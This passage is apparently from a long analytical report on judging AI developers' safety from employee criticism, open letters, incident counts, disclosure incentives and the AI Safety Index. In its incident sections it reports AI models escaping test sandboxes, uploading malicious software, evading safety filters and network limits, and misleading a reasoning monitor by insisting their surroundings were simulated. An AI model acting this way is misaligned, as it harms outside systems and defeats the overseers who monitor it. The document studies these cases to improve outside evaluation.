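When worried employees leave, a company can look as if it is improving. Suppose 300 of a developer's 3,000 employees think it is careless. Over a year, 60 of them leave, and the company replaces them with people who are not worried. The share of worried staff falls from 10% to 8%, though nobody has fixed anything.

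Hirschman also explained why some of the most worried people stay. They would still be in danger after leaving an organisation that endangers everyone, and they may convince themselves that they have to remain to prevent the worst. His examples included American officials who kept their posts during the Vietnam War. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, reported similar reasoning at AI companies, where many worried employees expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public. Staying at a developer therefore does not prove that an employee trusts it.

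Leaving can also change what a person thinks. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he did not realize how motivated his reasoning had been until he left. His doubts grew stronger over three months and hundreds of conversations, many with employees of other developers and people who work on AI safety. His letter is good evidence of what a thoughtful Anthropic employee may come to believe after leaving. He wrote it because he thought his former colleagues saw things differently, so it is weaker evidence of what they believe.

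The economist Timur Kuran studied people who stay and hide their opinions. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the term preference falsification for cases where social pressure leads someone to express a view they do not hold. In his account, each person has a threshold, which is how many others must speak out before they will say what they think. Kuran used thresholds to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

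A version of his example with ten alarmed employees shows how this works. One will speak alone, two will speak once two others have, and the other seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and ten others. The first person speaks and nobody follows, because no one is willing to be second. Now suppose that one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one. That person joins the first, which is enough for the next, and so on until nine have spoken. The employees are as alarmed as before, but an outsider counting public critics sees nine instead of one.

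Employees at AI companies have deliberately used this logic. In early 2026, hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter against government pressure to relax limits on military AI. They argued that the pressure "only works if none of us know where the others stand", quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

The reaction to Coxon's resignation fits Kuran's account less well than it first appears. Stanciuc reported that Hubinger agreed with Coxon within a day, but Hubinger had already been writing openly about catastrophic risks from AI for years, so the resignation probably did not free him to reveal a hidden opinion.

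### What the number of speakers can show

An invented example can help a reader interpret the number of employees who speak out. In a company of 3,000 employees, 1% (30 people) are alarmed about its conduct if it is careful, and 10% (300 people) if it is careless. Each alarmed person has a 5% chance of speaking publicly in a given year, whatever the others do. The expected number of speakers that year is therefore 1.5 at the careful company and 15 at the careless one.

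The probability that at least one person speaks is:

careful company: 1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79

careless company: 1 − 0.95^300 ≈ 1

The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.3, so hearing that an employee has spoken out raises an undecided reader's estimate that the company is careless from 50% to 56%. The careless company has ten times as many alarmed employees, but the careful one will probably have a public critic too.

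Ten independent speakers would be overwhelming evidence that the company is the careless one. The careless company would have exactly ten speakers in about 5% of years and the careful one in about one year in a million, a likelihood ratio of roughly 45,000.

Under the same assumptions, confirming that exactly one employee spoke out would be strong evidence that the company was careful, because a careless company would almost never have so few employees speak out. But someone who reads about a resignation usually knows only that at least one employee spoke out, since others may have done so without any reporter noticing.

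This depends on how readily alarmed employees speak. If staff at the careless company fear for their jobs or shares, their chance of speaking might be 0.5% instead of 5%. Both companies would then have an expected 1.5 public critics a year, and a reader couldn't distinguish them by counting critics. If the careful company also encourages criticism, and 10% of its alarmed employees speak, it will have about three public critics a year, twice as many as the careless one, so more criticism would be a good sign.

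Whether employees speak independently matters just as much. If one person speaks and nine others join in because the first did, as in Kuran's model, their statements are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

The number of public critics also depends on a company's size. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. If the share of alarmed employees and their readiness to speak had stayed the same, the company would have more than five times as many public critics. A run of resignations at a fast-growing developer may therefore reflect only its larger workforce.

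### Larger samples

In March 2024, the company Gladstone AI published a report commissioned by the US State Department, an early attempt to hear from more than a handful of insiders. Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. They were not a sample of laboratory staff, because some worked elsewhere. The project also naturally attracted people with doubts. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told Perrigo that it had served as a "clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe.

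One employee described a "lax approach to safety" at their company, and another thought their company had too few measures to contain a highly capable system. But the paper withholds the companies' names, so nobody can use these claims as evidence against a particular developer. The claims are also old, and fewer than a fifth of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 can have been there at the end of 2024.

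Far more people signed the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. A GitHub user saved a copy of the list on launch day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), when it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from staff at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total later reached 1,386.

Anyone at a frontier AI company could sign, so the signatories selected themselves, and the workforce they are counted against differs greatly between companies. Anthropic's 533 signatories are about 10% of its September workforce. The company probably had fewer employees in July, which would make the share somewhat higher. Google's 191 are about 0.1% of its parent company's employees, most of whom don't build frontier models. These percentages therefore don't show that Anthropic's staff are a hundred times as worried as Google's.

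Signing was also easy. *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, in The Business Times, reports that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both published supportive statements. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the signatories at launch, signed anonymously. Some may have wanted privacy, but people who hide their names on a letter their bosses support would probably be even more cautious about criticising those bosses.

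A missing signature shows very little, because some employees may not have heard of the letter or may have disliked its wording. thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the total had reached 1,224 a day after launch, so at least 90 people who were not on the list at launch already agreed with the letter or soon came to.

*AI employees sound alarm*, the Axios report of 24 November (Mills, 2026), draws on a much smaller group of more than two dozen people, assembled by a journalist. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been about 0.5% of its staff. Readers don't know how many people she approached or how many of them didn't reply because they were content with their employer.

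Two dozen informed people are enough to support Mills's claim that employees were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public, but they can't establish how many employees take each side. Mills reports that some insiders think the control problems can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models.

### Fear of AI and distrust of an employer

A larger sample doesn't help much if employees are asked about the risks of AI in general rather than their company's conduct. An employee can think AI may cause a catastrophe and also think their company is doing everything it reasonably can. Another may expect AI to turn out well but know that their manager skipped a safety test.

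Suppose 60% of staff fear a catastrophe at careful and careless companies alike, because both hire from the same field. If a randomly chosen employee expresses that fear, it is no evidence of whether the company is careless, since the likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose also that 5% of staff at careful companies and 30% at careless ones think their employer neglects known risks. If a randomly chosen employee says so, the likelihood ratio is 6, which would raise an undecided reader's probability that the company is careless from 50% to 86%.

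The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is almost entirely about danger. Its signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to the letter's site. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet or accuse any company of negligence. Thezvi thinks this mild wording was deliberate, because it let people sign whether or not they thought the time to intervene had come. The organisers gained signatures this way, but each signature reveals less about the signer.

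Coxon signed in July, six weeks before he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Amodei signed the same text. Readers cannot tell from the list which of the other signatories agreed with Coxon about Anthropic and which agreed with Amodei.

The comments are more informative, though only 70 of the original signatories left one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes how much the commenters disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately slowing AI could do more harm than good if done carelessly, and signed because he preferred a planned slowdown to an improvised one. In the copy that akrolsmir saved, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace was not yet dangerous, while David Clyde of OpenAI was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Swante Scholz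 of Google came closer to criticising his employer, writing that he worried it was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

Even that is not a charge of negligence, because a company can contribute to a race while taking every precaution it promised. Zarkesh made a similar argument at greater length. He called Anthropic's leaders sincere and, in a version he updated on 1 December, credited the company with letting in outside evaluators and delaying its next big training run. But he thought it had sped up the race overall, and that its distrust of competitors always gave it an excuse to stay ahead of them. Someone could accept all of this and still consider Anthropic the most careful developer.

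He also said competitive pressure was behind Anthropic's removal of the pledge to pause and its reversal of a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement in which a provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers. Readers can use the company's published policies to confirm that these changes took place, without knowing how many colleagues agree with him, but they can't confirm his explanation that way.

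Some of the employees Mills interviewed went further and feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These statements concern the employer, and they are the most relevant part of her report for judging a company. The number of silent colleagues also matters most here, because an executive who disagrees with a few unhappy researchers may be out of touch or may have heard from everyone else.

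### A survey of the whole staff

An anonymous survey of every employee would show whether those who speak are typical. Outsiders would have to run it, because employees may not trust their employer to protect their identities and a company could publish only the flattering results. Developers already ask their staff some uncomfortable questions. Landymore quotes an Anthropic employee who said in an internal survey that they felt they were "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". But a single survey answer, like a single post on X, doesn't show how many employees share that view.

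The survey should have separate questions about danger and negligence. One could ask how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and another whether the employee personally knows of a case in the past year in which the company went ahead despite a serious safety objection that nobody had answered. Employees should also give their type of work, in categories broad enough to keep them anonymous, so that readers can tell whether people close to release decisions answer differently from the sales staff.

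The organisers would have to publish the response rate. Suppose that 60% of 3,000 employees reply and that 8% of those report such a case, which is 144 people. The true share could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the 1,200 who didn't reply would have reported one, to about 45%, if all of them would have. With a response rate of 90% and the same 8%, the range narrows to between 7% and 17%. Without the response rate, a company could present 8% as reassuring even if the employees with the most to report had been too frightened to answer.

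A survey of current staff can miss the most worried people because they have already left, so recent leavers should get the same questions. Several developers should also take part at the same time. If 8% of one company's staff know of an unanswered objection, outsiders can best judge whether that is high by comparing it with the figures for its competitors.

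## How disclosure and publicity change the picture

Incidents pose the same difficulty as employees, because outsiders see only the ones that somebody noticed and made public. How many they see depends partly on how often a developer's models misbehave, but also on how hard the developer looks for misbehaviour and how much it publishes, so a developer that becomes more careful can attract more bad news.

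### From a test run to a headline

A run is one attempt by a model at a task. The number of incidents that the public can learn about from a developer is the product of four quantities:

visible incidents = runs × problem rate × share detected × share disclosed

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each run their models 200,000 times. A's models misbehave in 0.5% of runs, and A detects 80% of these cases and discloses half of those it detects. B's models misbehave in 2% of runs, but B detects only 20% of these cases and discloses 5% of those it detects.

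| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Runs with a problem | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Detected by the company | 800 | 800 |
| Disclosed | 400 | 40 |

Company A looks ten times worse than company B, although A's models misbehave a quarter as often. B's managers may sincerely believe the two companies are equally safe, because each has found 800 cases of misbehavior.

Changes over time can mislead in the same way. Suppose that a year earlier A's models misbehaved in 0.75% of runs, and that A detected 40% of the cases and disclosed half of those. The number of publicly visible incidents would have risen by a third, from 300 to 400, even though the problem rate fell by a third. We can safely infer only a minimum problem rate from a count, which is 0.2% for 400 visible incidents in 200,000 runs.

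The worst problems may also be among the hardest to detect. After its models broke into outside systems during hacking tests, Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught three of the break-ins. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning caught two. It would have missed the case that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and this reasoning misled the monitor. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

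The search for those break-ins also shows how much a rate depends on the total it is measured against. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that the three incidents from Anthropic's first review involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That review had missed some runs with internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of tests unrelated to hacking. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe.

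Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but Anthropic's models had not become nearly 3,000 times safer. Most of the added transcripts came from work that was unlikely to produce such a break-in, and they show how thoroughly the company searched. A better denominator for the risk would be the number of hacking tests in which someone had mistakenly left internet access open.

### The report of tens of thousands of incidents

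On 26 September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The count covered any step by a frontier model that outside evaluators "would consider problematic", whether or not the step succeeded. It included escapes from test environments and hijacked websites, as well as failed attempts to get past a safeguard. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies.

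Some of the cases came from tests resembling red-teaming, but Axios's sources did not say what share. If 95% did, the total would mainly reflect how much testing the companies do. If 5% did, the models would have misbehaved thousands of times without being provoked.

The number of runs is just as uncertain. Axios's sources said Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more, so even a small percentage of bad runs could produce tens of thousands of incidents. This explanation is strongest if the total is in the millions, since 20,000 incidents would be 10% of 200,000 runs but 2% of a million. They would be only 0.004% of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, although that compares two companies' incidents with one company's records. A reader who knows only that there were tens of thousands of incidents can't tell whether models misbehave in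 one run in ten or one in tens of thousands.

Axios inferred from the large number of incidents that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". The number supports the claim that there were many more incidents than the public had heard of. It is weaker evidence of complexity, because thousands of the cases might repeat one trick. The total was also likely to grow as the companies searched. Sam Altman, explaining why OpenAI had been slow to disclose incidents, mentioned "petabytes of agent activity logs", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so a company could keep finding old incidents for months even if no new ones occurred.

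Other outlets then retold the story. Asianet Newsable kept the point about hundreds of thousands of runs. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing 'tens of thousands' of security incidents* mentioned the red-teaming but attributed the incidents to "rogue AI" in its headline. Axios had listed "self-prompting" among the behaviours, and Digital Trends changed this to "self-improving using messages left by other AI agents". Self-improvement is much more alarming, and nothing in Axios's list supports it.

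Some people at OpenAI told Axios that they saw the Hugging Face breach as a one-off, because the testing was unusual and involved an unreleased model. They expected improved controls to make later disclosures less severe.

That prediction would probably come true for a while even if the controls had not improved. Altman called the breach the most severe incident OpenAI had seen, and after a very large number of incidents, the next few are unlikely to be worse than the worst so far. Suppose a company has had 20,000 incidents and its models and controls stay the same. The chance that the next incident is worse than all the earlier ones is 1 in 20,001. But over the next 20,000 incidents, the chance that at least one is worse than all the earlier ones is 50%, because the worst of all 40,000 is equally likely to fall in either half. A few months of milder disclosures would therefore be weak evidence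 for the one-off view. Evidence that the new controls had stopped similar attempts would be much stronger.

### The 1.5% figure for Claude Opus 5.5

Axios illustrated its report with a statistic from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released that week. The model tried to escape its sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. But these were adversarial tests in which the model couldn't solve the task without escaping, so the statistic doesn't measure how often it tries to escape in general.

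Suppose that one ordinary task in 1,000 is impossible in the same way, and that the model behaves as it did in the tests. It would then try to escape in 1.5 of every 100,000 tasks. That might still be a serious problem, since a model that handled 10 million ordinary tasks a day would make 150 attempts. But nobody can calculate the everyday rate without knowing how often users set impossible tasks of this kind.

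A model's rate of misconduct can differ greatly between settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 5 reported that monitoring of internal use had caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to gain illegitimate access to a service. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses. When Anthropic later recreated parts of the break-ins in simulations, Opus 5 took harmful steps about 30% of the time, a rate at least 3,000 times higher. Both rates may be accurate, because the lower one covers problems the monitors could detect in everyday work, while the higher one covers situations that Anthropic had modelled on some of its worst cases. A critic or a press officer could therefore quote whichever rate suited them.

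Comparing models on the same test is more useful. In one simulated task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and Opus 5 did so in 30%, which is an improvement. Anthropic is still cautious about this comparison because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

Harder tests also produce worse figures. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it had extended its alignment testing to impossible tasks and to scenarios based on real incidents. A competitor that set only solvable tasks might report no escape attempts from an identical model. Treating the 1.5% as a mark against Anthropic would give its competitors a reason to keep their tests easy.

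Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports another result that may matter more to customers. When Anthropic tested models as agents without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated. A malicious user can make such a request at any time, whereas an escape attempt like those in the sandbox tests requires an unusual task. The figures also need independent confirmation. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but it examined how much the model could speed up AI research and did not assess its alignment.

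### Error reports in hospitals and aviation

Hospitals have tried to interpret counts like these for decades. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. She expected units with good leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors. Staff answered a survey about their managers and colleagues, while medical researchers spent six months identifying errors from patients' charts and visits to the units. The detected error rates differed about tenfold, but the units with better leadership and closer teamwork tended to have higher rates.

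Edmondson suspected that nurses in those units were more willing to talk about mistakes. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then observed the units, interviewed the staff, and ranked the units by openness. His ranking almost matched their ranking by detected errors. Edmondson concluded that the well-led units were probably catching more of their errors, while nurses in the less open units were hiding mistakes for fear of blame. But eight units are a very small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each had really made, so the study can't rule out that some of the open units made more.

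Larger studies support part of Edmondson's explanation. Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) found that acute hospitals in England that reported more incidents scored better on staff surveys of safety culture and had better ratings for managing risk. But they did not have lower death rates after adjustment for the kinds of patients they treated.

Howell and colleagues reached a similar result in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015), using nearly 5.9 million incident reports from England over about a decade. Hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims per bed, as one would expect if they were safer or handled mistakes better. But reporting rates had no significant relationship with deaths or patient satisfaction, and the researchers advised against using them to judge a hospital's safety. Death rates are a crude measure and could hide a small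 benefit, since most hospital deaths are not caused by mistakes. Still, these studies give no reason to treat a long list of incidents as proof that a hospital is safe.

Safety culture does seem to matter when researchers measure harm without relying on staff to report it. Mardon and colleagues (2010) compared staff surveys from 179 American hospitals with complications recorded in administrative data, and found that hospitals with a better safety culture tended to have fewer complications. The study looked at hospitals at one point in time, so it doesn't show that the culture caused the difference.

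Voluntary reports can also miss almost all harm. Classen and colleagues (2011) had reviewers search 795 patient records from three American hospitals for signs of harm. They found 354 adverse events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had found 4. If staff report about 1% of the harm, one nurse becoming more conscientious could double the number of reports, even if patients were no worse off.

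Airlines had an even clearer reason to collect reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and other aviation workers report hazards confidentially to NASA. NASA removes their names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot sent a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

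The system has produced many warnings, but NASA cautions against using its reports to estimate how common a problem is. Pilots choose whether to report, and those who think the regulator may have noticed a violation have a particular reason to do so. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) compared non-fatal incidents with passengers' risk of death at US airlines. Airlines with more incidents did not have a higher risk, and the correlation was slightly negative. Fatal crashes are too rare for this to show that incidents are a good sign, but it does undermine the assumption that an airline with more incidents must be more dangerous.

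AI developers have an advantage over hospitals because they can search records of what their models did without waiting for someone to admit a mistake. A developer that finds few incidents may therefore not have funded the search. But employees still decide what to search for and what to tell their managers, so the fear of blame that Edmondson described can reduce the number of incidents recorded here too.

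### Audiences

Publicity distorts the picture further because the public doesn't pay equal attention to all disclosures by companies and employees. Coxon's resignation thread reportedly reached 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's and 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's letter. Mint's figure for Coxon, 125 million, may come from an earlier count. X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen and can count the same person several times, so these figures don't show how many people read each post.

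By these figures, Coxon had about 28 times as many views as Leike, but Leike's complaint about computing power was better evidence about an employer. Sharma's letter had the smallest audience of the three and the fewest details to check, so a small audience isn't a sign of reliable evidence either.

Research on social media suggests why the size of a claim's audience may not reflect the quality of its evidence. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) traced about 126,000 stories on Twitter that fact-checkers had judged true or false. People were 70% more likely to repost the false ones, perhaps because those stories were more novel. William Brady and colleagues (2017) studied more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and found that each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more reposts. Neither study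 implies that Coxon was wrong. But a researcher who warns that AI could kill everyone has a great advantage in attracting attention over one who complains about the allocation of computers, regardless of which one knows more.

By Bayes' rule, a post's popularity is evidence about a company only if the post would have been less popular had its claim been false. Readers usually share a post without checking it, so its popularity adds little evidence. A large audience can help indirectly, because it gives colleagues and the company a reason to respond. Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon is useful evidence regardless of how many people read it, but he might not have written it if nobody had noticed the thread.

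### Candour and self-interest

When a developer discloses an incident voluntarily, readers can take it as a sign of honesty or as public relations. Anthropic's disclosures in the summer of 2026 give some support to both views.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, announced the first three break-ins and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew its July description of the break-ins as closer to operational failures and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now thought the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it admitted that its testing before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. It also published the full record of the Mythos 5 break-in and agreed to let METR investigate,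 with permission for employees to share confidential information. A company that cared only about its image would probably not have revised its July account.

Disclosure also had downsides. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* quotes Ilia Kolochenko, a security entrepreneur and lawyer, warning that victims could file criminal complaints. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

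Anthropic's disclosure can be read as self-interested. Anthropic reviewed its tests after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and it published the results nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when a confession was bound to look less unusual. The affected organisations could also have gone public themselves. Anthropic emphasises that each break-in involved a single copy of Claude that never coordinated with other agents, which contrasts favourably with OpenAI's swarm. It also cites the incidents as a reason to slow AI development across the industry, a policy its chief executive was already promoting. Incidents can also advertise a model's abilities, and Kolochenko warned that companies "are playing with fire" when they use them for marketing or fundraising.

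These motives are compatible. A company can disclose out of honesty and be glad that doing so helps its policy campaign. A detailed confession may also be a calculated way to earn trust. Readers can learn more from what a disclosure contains than from guessing at its motive. The correction of the July account and the disclosure that Anthropic's own monitor failed deserve particular weight, because both are unflattering and the company could have withheld them. The statement that no other case was as severe deserves less weight until METR or someone else has checked it.

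Economists have a theory of when silence should count against a company. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman argued separately in 1981 that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods at no cost will eventually reveal it. The best sellers speak first, and buyers then think less of those who stay silent. This gives the next-best a reason to speak, and so on, until only the worst are silent. Ronald Dye (1985) showed that this argument can fail when buyers aren't sure that a seller has any information, because a seller with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one with no news. A developer that has never searched its records is in much the same position, and can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents. A developer's silence should therefore count against it only if outsiders know that it has searched.

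Public reactions affect how much developers look for problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* included the size of the search in its headline. The outlet's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which drew on the company's own Risk Report, was worse for Anthropic. The article also noted that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still justified a "very low" rating and had raised the rating only because of uncertainty. It is fair to criticize a real gap in safeguards, but if a company learns that a frank report brings worse coverage than no report, its next one is likely to be less frank.

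### What developers have to report

Mandatory reporting would remove some of this choice. Two sets of rules already require developers to report some incidents, mainly the most serious.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

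- death or bodily injury that results from someone gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), altering them or stealing them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
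- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach caused no known deaths or injuries, so it would probably count only under the deception rule. The same is true of Anthropic's four break-ins, and Anthropic wrote that Claude had never tried to conceal what it did. Most of the cases in the Axios report would fall well short of the act's definitions. Reports made under the act are confidential. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary, but readers will not be able to use it to compare developers.

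Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The Hugging Face breach fits the code's category of cybersecurity breaches better than it fits any category on California's list. But these reports, like California's, go to officials, and neither set of rules requires a developer to publish how many runs its incidents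 came from.

A more useful rule would make every developer count the same things. It would have to specify whether a failed attempt is an incident, and it would have to separate adversarial tests from ordinary use. Developers would report the number of runs in each category and the dates they detected and disclosed each serious case. Outsiders could then calculate rates, and a company would gain nothing by publishing less than its competitors.

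Even if developers A and B had to disclose everything they detected, each would report 800 incidents in 200,000 runs, a rate of 0.4%. B would look as safe as A although its models misbehave four times as often. Penalties based on the reported number would make this problem worse by giving both developers a reason to search less. Aviation regulators reduced this problem by making it safer for pilots to report an honest mistake than to hide it.

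Outside evaluators could measure a developer's detection rate by planting staged breaches in its systems and counting how many its monitors find. If A's monitors found 80 of 100 and B's found 20, dividing each company's 800 detected cases by its detection rate would give the true totals, 1,000 for A and 4,000 for B. The estimate would be too low if staged breaches were easier to spot than real ones, so evaluators would have to include difficult cases, such as a model that, like Mythos 5, keeps writing that nothing around it is real.

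## Can company-wide assessments do better?

Planting staged breaches requires a developer's cooperation, and until the autumn of 2026 hardly any outsiders had that much access. People who assess whole companies have mostly worked from public documents. Their assessments cover far more than one resignation or accident and apply the same standard to several developers. But companies decide most of what assessors see, and assessors can be tempted to grade what is easy to observe, such as a well-written policy.

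### The AI Safety Index

The best-known assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index twice a year. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether outsiders test a model before release, how well the model performs on safety benchmarks, and how good the company's whistleblowing policy is.

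The institute's staff collect evidence from system cards, research papers, policies and news reports. They also send each company a survey, which five of the nine answered in 2026. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best, weighing the indicators as they see fit. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages them within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

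The table compares the newest scores with those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025). The last column gives the 2026 grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
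| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic's score barely changed in a year in which it dropped its pledge to pause. The experts criticised that decision but praised the company's transparency and its tests for dangerous capabilities. Because their individual grades are confidential, readers can't tell how much dropping the pledge lowered the score. The D+ is more relevant than the C+ for someone who mainly wants to know whether Anthropic could control a far more capable model.

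The Index is most useful for finding patterns that can't be seen in a single case. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. A reader who knew only about Anthropic's rewrite might have blamed Anthropic's character for a change that most of its main competitors were also making.

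The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report for the Index and has to assume they are telling the truth. It says it often can't distinguish a company that does little on safety from one that does more but discloses little. It also warns that focusing on practices it can document may lead it to undervalue safety culture.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A careful developer could decline to sign because it disagreed with the ban, so a refusal is poor evidence of carelessness.

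### Grading companies by what their leaders say

Another indicator measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and communicate their concerns. For the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave its experts an evidence sheet on this indicator, mostly made up of quotations from executives. OpenAI's entry contrasts Sam Altman's early warnings about the end of the world with a 2025 post in which he expected the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable". Google DeepMind's entry pairs warnings from its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with a remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the biggest risk could be missing out.

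The evidence on DeepSeek is much thinner. The institute's staff described the company as increasingly engaged with existential risk, largely because of what one researcher, Chen Deli, said at a conference. The remarks they quoted were about people losing their jobs and society being shaken, not extinction. They also mentioned a talk on ethical guardrails by DeepSeek's head of AI governance. Relying so heavily on one researcher's remarks repeats the inference from employee to company that a company-wide assessment ought to replace.

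A chief executive's warning is direct evidence of how openly a company's leaders discuss danger, which is all the indicator is meant to measure. That evidence becomes misleading when a reader treats the overall grade as a measure of precautions. The Future of Life Institute itself concluded in July 2026 that public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were an unreliable guide to what those companies did.

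The effect on the overall score is probably small. If the experts weighed all ten indicators for information sharing equally, this one would make up a tenth of one domain, or a sixtieth of the total. A company that went from an F to an A on it would gain 4/60, or about 0.07 points, compared with Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI. But the experts may give it more weight than that, and leaders' statements also count in other domains. The existential safety recommendations for Mistral, for example, criticise its leaders for playing down the risks of advanced AI.

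### Scoring promises on paper

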